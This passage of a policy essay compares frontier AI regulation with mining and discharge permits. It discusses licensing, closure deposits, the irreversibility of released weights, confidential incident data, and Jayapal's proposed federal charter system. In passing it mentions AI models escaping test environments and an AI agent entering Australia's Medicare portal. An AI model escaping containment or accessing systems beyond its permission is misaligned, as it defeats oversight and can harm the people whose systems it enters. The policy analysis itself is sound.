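The AI rules go further on one point, because a signatory to the EU's Code of Practice has to reconsider its safety case after an incident at a competitor, whereas a mine's duty to give notice mostly concerns its own site. But a discharge permit expires, so the authority reviews it again even if nobody reports a change. No AI regime in the table has a comparable expiry date. New York's disclosure statement is renewable, but it does not cover safety.

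No AI authority holds a deposit either. Ekati's deposit was possible because engineers could estimate the cost of cleaning up, but nobody can estimate the cost of a cyberattack that a model might carry out. Some costs of a developer's collapse are easier to predict, such as keeping the model's weights secure, preserving the records and answering investigators. If these tasks cost a hypothetical $3 million a year, a $30 million deposit would cover ten years, ignoring interest and inflation.

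### Pollution has agreed units

A reading of 0.3 milligrams of copper per litre means the same thing at every mine, but AI test results are harder to compare because developers mostly choose their own tests and thresholds.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls for tests that work the same way across models, leave little to the evaluator's judgement and strongly indicate real danger. It also points out that a capability is dangerous only if the model lets people do more harm than they could without it. The same score could therefore be alarming in March and unremarkable in September if freely available models had reached it by then, whereas copper discharged by one mine remains harmful even if other mines discharge it too.

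Carpenter (2024) examined whether approval in the style of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, would suit frontier AI. The problems he lists include Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and the difficulty of defining whether the product is the model alone or the model with its tools and safeguards.

Companies' own proposals have not filled the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal rules gave far more detail on how the rules would override state law than on the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors they would need.

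A discharge limit cannot be copied directly, because no official could write a maximum quantity of "loss of control" into a permit. The rest of the permit would still work for AI. An authority could fix the test method, require the developer to report every run, and count events that have natural units. Escapes from a test environment per million runs, for example, would be comparable to seabirds caught per million hooks in fishing. Such a count would not show how much harm an escape could do, and it would still need an outside check.

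### A mine stays put

Inspectors can visit a mine at its one location, whereas a hosted model may change several times a year and serve customers in dozens of countries.

Mines also change, so their permits require notice of planned alterations. Frontier AI differs mainly in how fast it changes. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, notes that new frontier models appear within months of each other, while an agency such as the FDA can take years to decide. A five-year permit would probably outlast the model it covers. Change notices therefore matter more for AI than expiry dates do. Anderljung and colleagues propose having outside testers ready to assess a planned change before the developer makes it.

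An authority must also decide which activity to license. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes a single licence that a developer obtains before training, with conditions it must keep meeting until the model is in use. The alternative is separate licences for the owners of the hardware, the developers and the companies that deploy the model.

National borders are harder to deal with. In June, an American order about foreign users cut off Anthropic's customers everywhere, and Australia had no regulatory relationship with OpenAI when an agent entered the country's Medicare portal. A country can still set conditions for access to its own market, as the EU does, but it may learn of a problem only if other governments pass on their reports. The comparison with resource permits still holds, but these differences call for faster reviews and for shared incident reports, which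 resource regulators need less often.

### Released weights cannot be recalled

Withdrawing permission works for a hosted model, as it did for Anthropic's two models in June, but not for published weights, because anyone can keep a copy. Unpublished weights may not stay secret either. Anderljung and colleagues recount that Meta offered researchers access to its LLaMA model's weights in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

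The comparison with resource permits fails on revocation once a developer has published a model's weights. An authority could fine the developer or stop its next release, but copies of the model would remain in use. Mining authorities face a milder version of this problem, because cancelling a licence does not remove the waste, so they settle closure plans and financial deposits before the damage occurs. The equivalent for AI is to carry out most of the scrutiny before the weights are published.

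Anderljung and colleagues suggest a process for models whose test results are inconclusive. The developer would limit who receives the weights and watch for new techniques that make the model more dangerous. The restrictions could end after perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk. An authority could let the developer run the model as a hosted service during that period. The wait would be expensive for a company whose business depends on open models, and a year without incidents on a monitored service would not show what people might do with an unmonitored copy.

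A model can be stolen before release, so security conditions would have to begin during development. There are precedents for that. The US requires a special certificate to test experimental aircraft, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections even if they never sell anything.

### Much of the data is confidential

A neighbour can read a mine's discharge figures and sue over them, but an AI developer's logs can be harder to make public because they may contain private conversations or instructions for exploiting an unrepaired flaw.

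Camera monitoring on fishing boats is a partial model for protecting sensitive records during review. Analysts compare the footage with logbooks, and nobody has to publish film of the crew at work. An AI authority could read a sample of raw records in a secure setting and publish only totals, such as the number of incidents and the time each took to report. A regulator's archive of model weaknesses would still be an obvious target for spies. Anderljung and colleagues say the authority should also collect only what it clearly needs, limit how long it keeps the data and let few people see it.

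Confidentiality changes the design of these duties, because officials have to do more of the checking if the public cannot check the figures. A standing body with access to the confidential records, like the monitoring agency at Ekati, could do some of the checking that neighbours and their lawyers do under the Clean Water Act.

### The state owns the resource

Governments own many minerals and fisheries, or hold them in trust for the public. As owner or trustee, a government can charge a company for taking these resources and attach conditions. It has no such claim on software that a company wrote.

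Many permits do not depend on ownership. A factory on private land still needs a permit to discharge into a river. Anderljung and colleagues cite licensing in air travel, power generation, medicines and banking, where the usual reason is the danger to other people. AI regulation can be justified for the same reason.

The government does not own frontier models, so it lacks a landlord's freedom to refuse permission. It needs a statute, and its conditions must relate to a public purpose that a court will accept. In an interview with Lawfare about the Trump administration's vetting plans, Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require review before release. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* raises a US constitutional objection, arguing that requiring approval for tools that generate speech resembles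 prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has spoken. That argument is stronger against a condition on a chatbot's political answers than against a test of whether a model can hack into a power station. Ownership therefore affects the legal basis for the duties and the conditions the government can impose, but the comparison with resource permits otherwise holds.

### The case for licensing

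Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing in a 2023 paper. They reasoned that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that capabilities spread quickly. Fines are imposed after harm has occurred, but requiring a licence to deploy a model widely, and perhaps another to develop it, would let the authority act earlier.

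The paper proposed this only for the riskiest activities, and said it could be excessive for the models of the time. It also warned that rules written too soon could lock in poor methods, that a regulator without enough experts could fall under the industry's influence, and that regulation can strengthen established companies. Several of its contributors worked at such companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

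Supporters now cite events as well as forecasts. Sexton sees the recall of Fable 5 as improvised licensing and wants Congress to replace it with mandatory vetting that continues after release. Under his proposal, blocks on models would be temporary and reversible where possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first. He objects that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it.

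In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a framework under which government examiners would test models and inspect each developer's safety practices from the outset. Private reviewers might assist later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research.

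At least one developer supports a power to block releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that on 10 June Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing and a legal power to stop dangerous deployments. Two days later, the government stopped a deployment by Anthropic. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its dominance.

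For continuing duties, the main attraction of a licence is that the company can lose it. Let *W* be what losing permission would cost a developer, and *v* the chance that the authority would really withdraw it after discovering a concealed incident. The expected penalty on discovery is then

S = vW.

If permission to offer a model is worth $2 billion to its developer and the chance of losing it is only 1 percent, the expected loss is $20 million, twenty times California's maximum fine for one violation. But if hospitals and banks depend on the model, officials may never be willing to withdraw permission. The expected loss would then be close to zero, so smaller sanctions would still be necessary.

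### The case against

Opponents of mandatory vetting, such as Lyons (2026) in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expect it to do little for security while significantly harming innovation and competition.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that the burden would fall unevenly, because large companies can hire compliance teams and survive a delayed launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. If approval cost $10 million, a company earning $10 billion a year would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, and a company earning $50 million would spend 20 percent. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* makes a similar objection, calling a licence a vehicle for "incumbent enrichment", though it sees value in standards and a new federal agency. The objection is somewhat weaker if the licence covers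 only models above a very high compute threshold, because a company that can pay to train such a model can probably pay for the review.

Delay harms customers even when every developer waits equally long, because they get improvements later, including tools for repairing software flaws. If the rules left out foreign open models, as the White House framework does, American developers would also lose ground to those models. A fixed deadline, like the one in the American AI Security Act, would limit the delay.

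A lack of expertise may be the hardest objection to answer quickly. Sexton, who favours vetting, concedes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, cannot assess models systematically on its $15 million budget, and he wants at least $100 million a year. More money would help, but the agency would be competing with developers for the same people.

Officials could also abuse an approval power. The Cato Institute (2026) fears that they would use it to retaliate against companies they dislike, particularly when the product can create expressive content. The Center for American Progress has much the same worry about the present informal system and suggests that Congress might need power to override a restriction. Their agreement carries more weight because the two organisations disagree about regulation generally. A statute with published criteria and court review would reduce the risk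 of abuse, but officials would still have discretion over a product whose risks have no agreed unit of measurement.

Most of these objections concern permission to launch. They are much weaker against a duty to report an incident within three days, which delays no release and requires little work unless there is an incident to report.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules*, the 2024 chapter by Schuett, Anderljung and three colleagues, takes a middle position. A principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities using a specified protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

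The chapter recommends starting mainly with binding principles, having regulators and outsiders closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's staff. More rules would follow as knowledge improved. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* took a similar position in October 2026.

The recommendation depends on seven stated assumptions, including that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. These two are hard to reconcile, because judging whether a safety case is adequate takes considerable expertise, and principles cost more to enforce, according to the chapter itself. An understaffed authority might accept whatever the developer called safe.

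A single duty can also need both precise rules and broad principles. California's precise definition of an incident apparently left out the Hugging Face breach, so a broader principle would have worked better there. But its 15-day deadline is a rule that leaves a developer less room to argue than "promptly" would. Resource permits similarly set exact sampling methods and deadlines, but also require the company to report facts that nobody anticipated.

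### Jayapal's charter framework

The proposal closest to a renewable permit came from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, published by her office on 1 October 2026, describes a framework that would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States. The framework is modeled on national bank charters.

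Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal for Congress to approve AI companies worth $1 billion or more and for a new National AI Charter Authority to approve smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would need separate federal approval after tests in isolated government facilities. Officials and certified non-profits could also test systems already in use.

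Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, much as a mine's officer signs its discharge report. But the mine's officer vouches for specific figures obtained by an approved method, while an AI executive who certified that a model was "safe" would be giving an opinion, and a prosecutor would generally have to prove that the executive knew it was false. The threat of perjury would be more effective if the form asked for facts, such as the number of incidents, the date the company discovered each one and every test it had skipped. Even then, executives could truthfully certify that they knew of no incidents if nobody had looked. The framework partly addresses this with a legal duty to identify systemic risks and an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board.

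The ten-year interval between charter reapprovals is twice the maximum term of a discharge permit. A company that released a major model every six months would release 20 in that time. The charter covers the company, and each high-risk system needs its own approval, which makes the long interval less lax than it sounds. It mainly affects matters such as ownership and governance, although a company's safety culture can also deteriorate well within a decade.

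Approval by Congress would prevent one president from deciding alone, but it would subject each large company to a political vote. A developer could lose its charter over its politics, or keep it despite poor safety because it employed many people in politically important districts.

In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal writes that companies that did not comply would "get shut down" and that executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences. Inspectors could also order an emergency shutdown, which would stop a hosted model but not copies that other people had already downloaded. Broadband Breakfast describes charter fees, civil penalties and a tax, but no deposit to pay for an orderly closure.

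Many of the terms have little to do with safety reports. Unions and public-interest groups would get board seats, and companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that Jayapal, when asked, said Amazon Web Services would have to choose one and sell the other. A "Monopoly Data Tax" would fund payments to Americans, on the argument that companies built their wealth on the public's data. The tax resembles a royalty on a public resource and would give governments some of the ownership claim they otherwise lack over software.

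Jayapal argues that Congress should deal with the risks together because they share a cause in the structure of the market. Former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan endorsed the plan, comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. Because the plan bundles its measures, a legislator who wants quarterly certifications also has to accept the break-up of cloud companies. The framework also does not define "AI company". If the term covered a ten-person firm that builds a scheduling tool on somebody else's model, the objection about entrenching large companies would fully apply.

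The framework is not yet a bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several rival proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. The law firm expects the new Democratic majorities to press for legislation on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry, as Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* notes.
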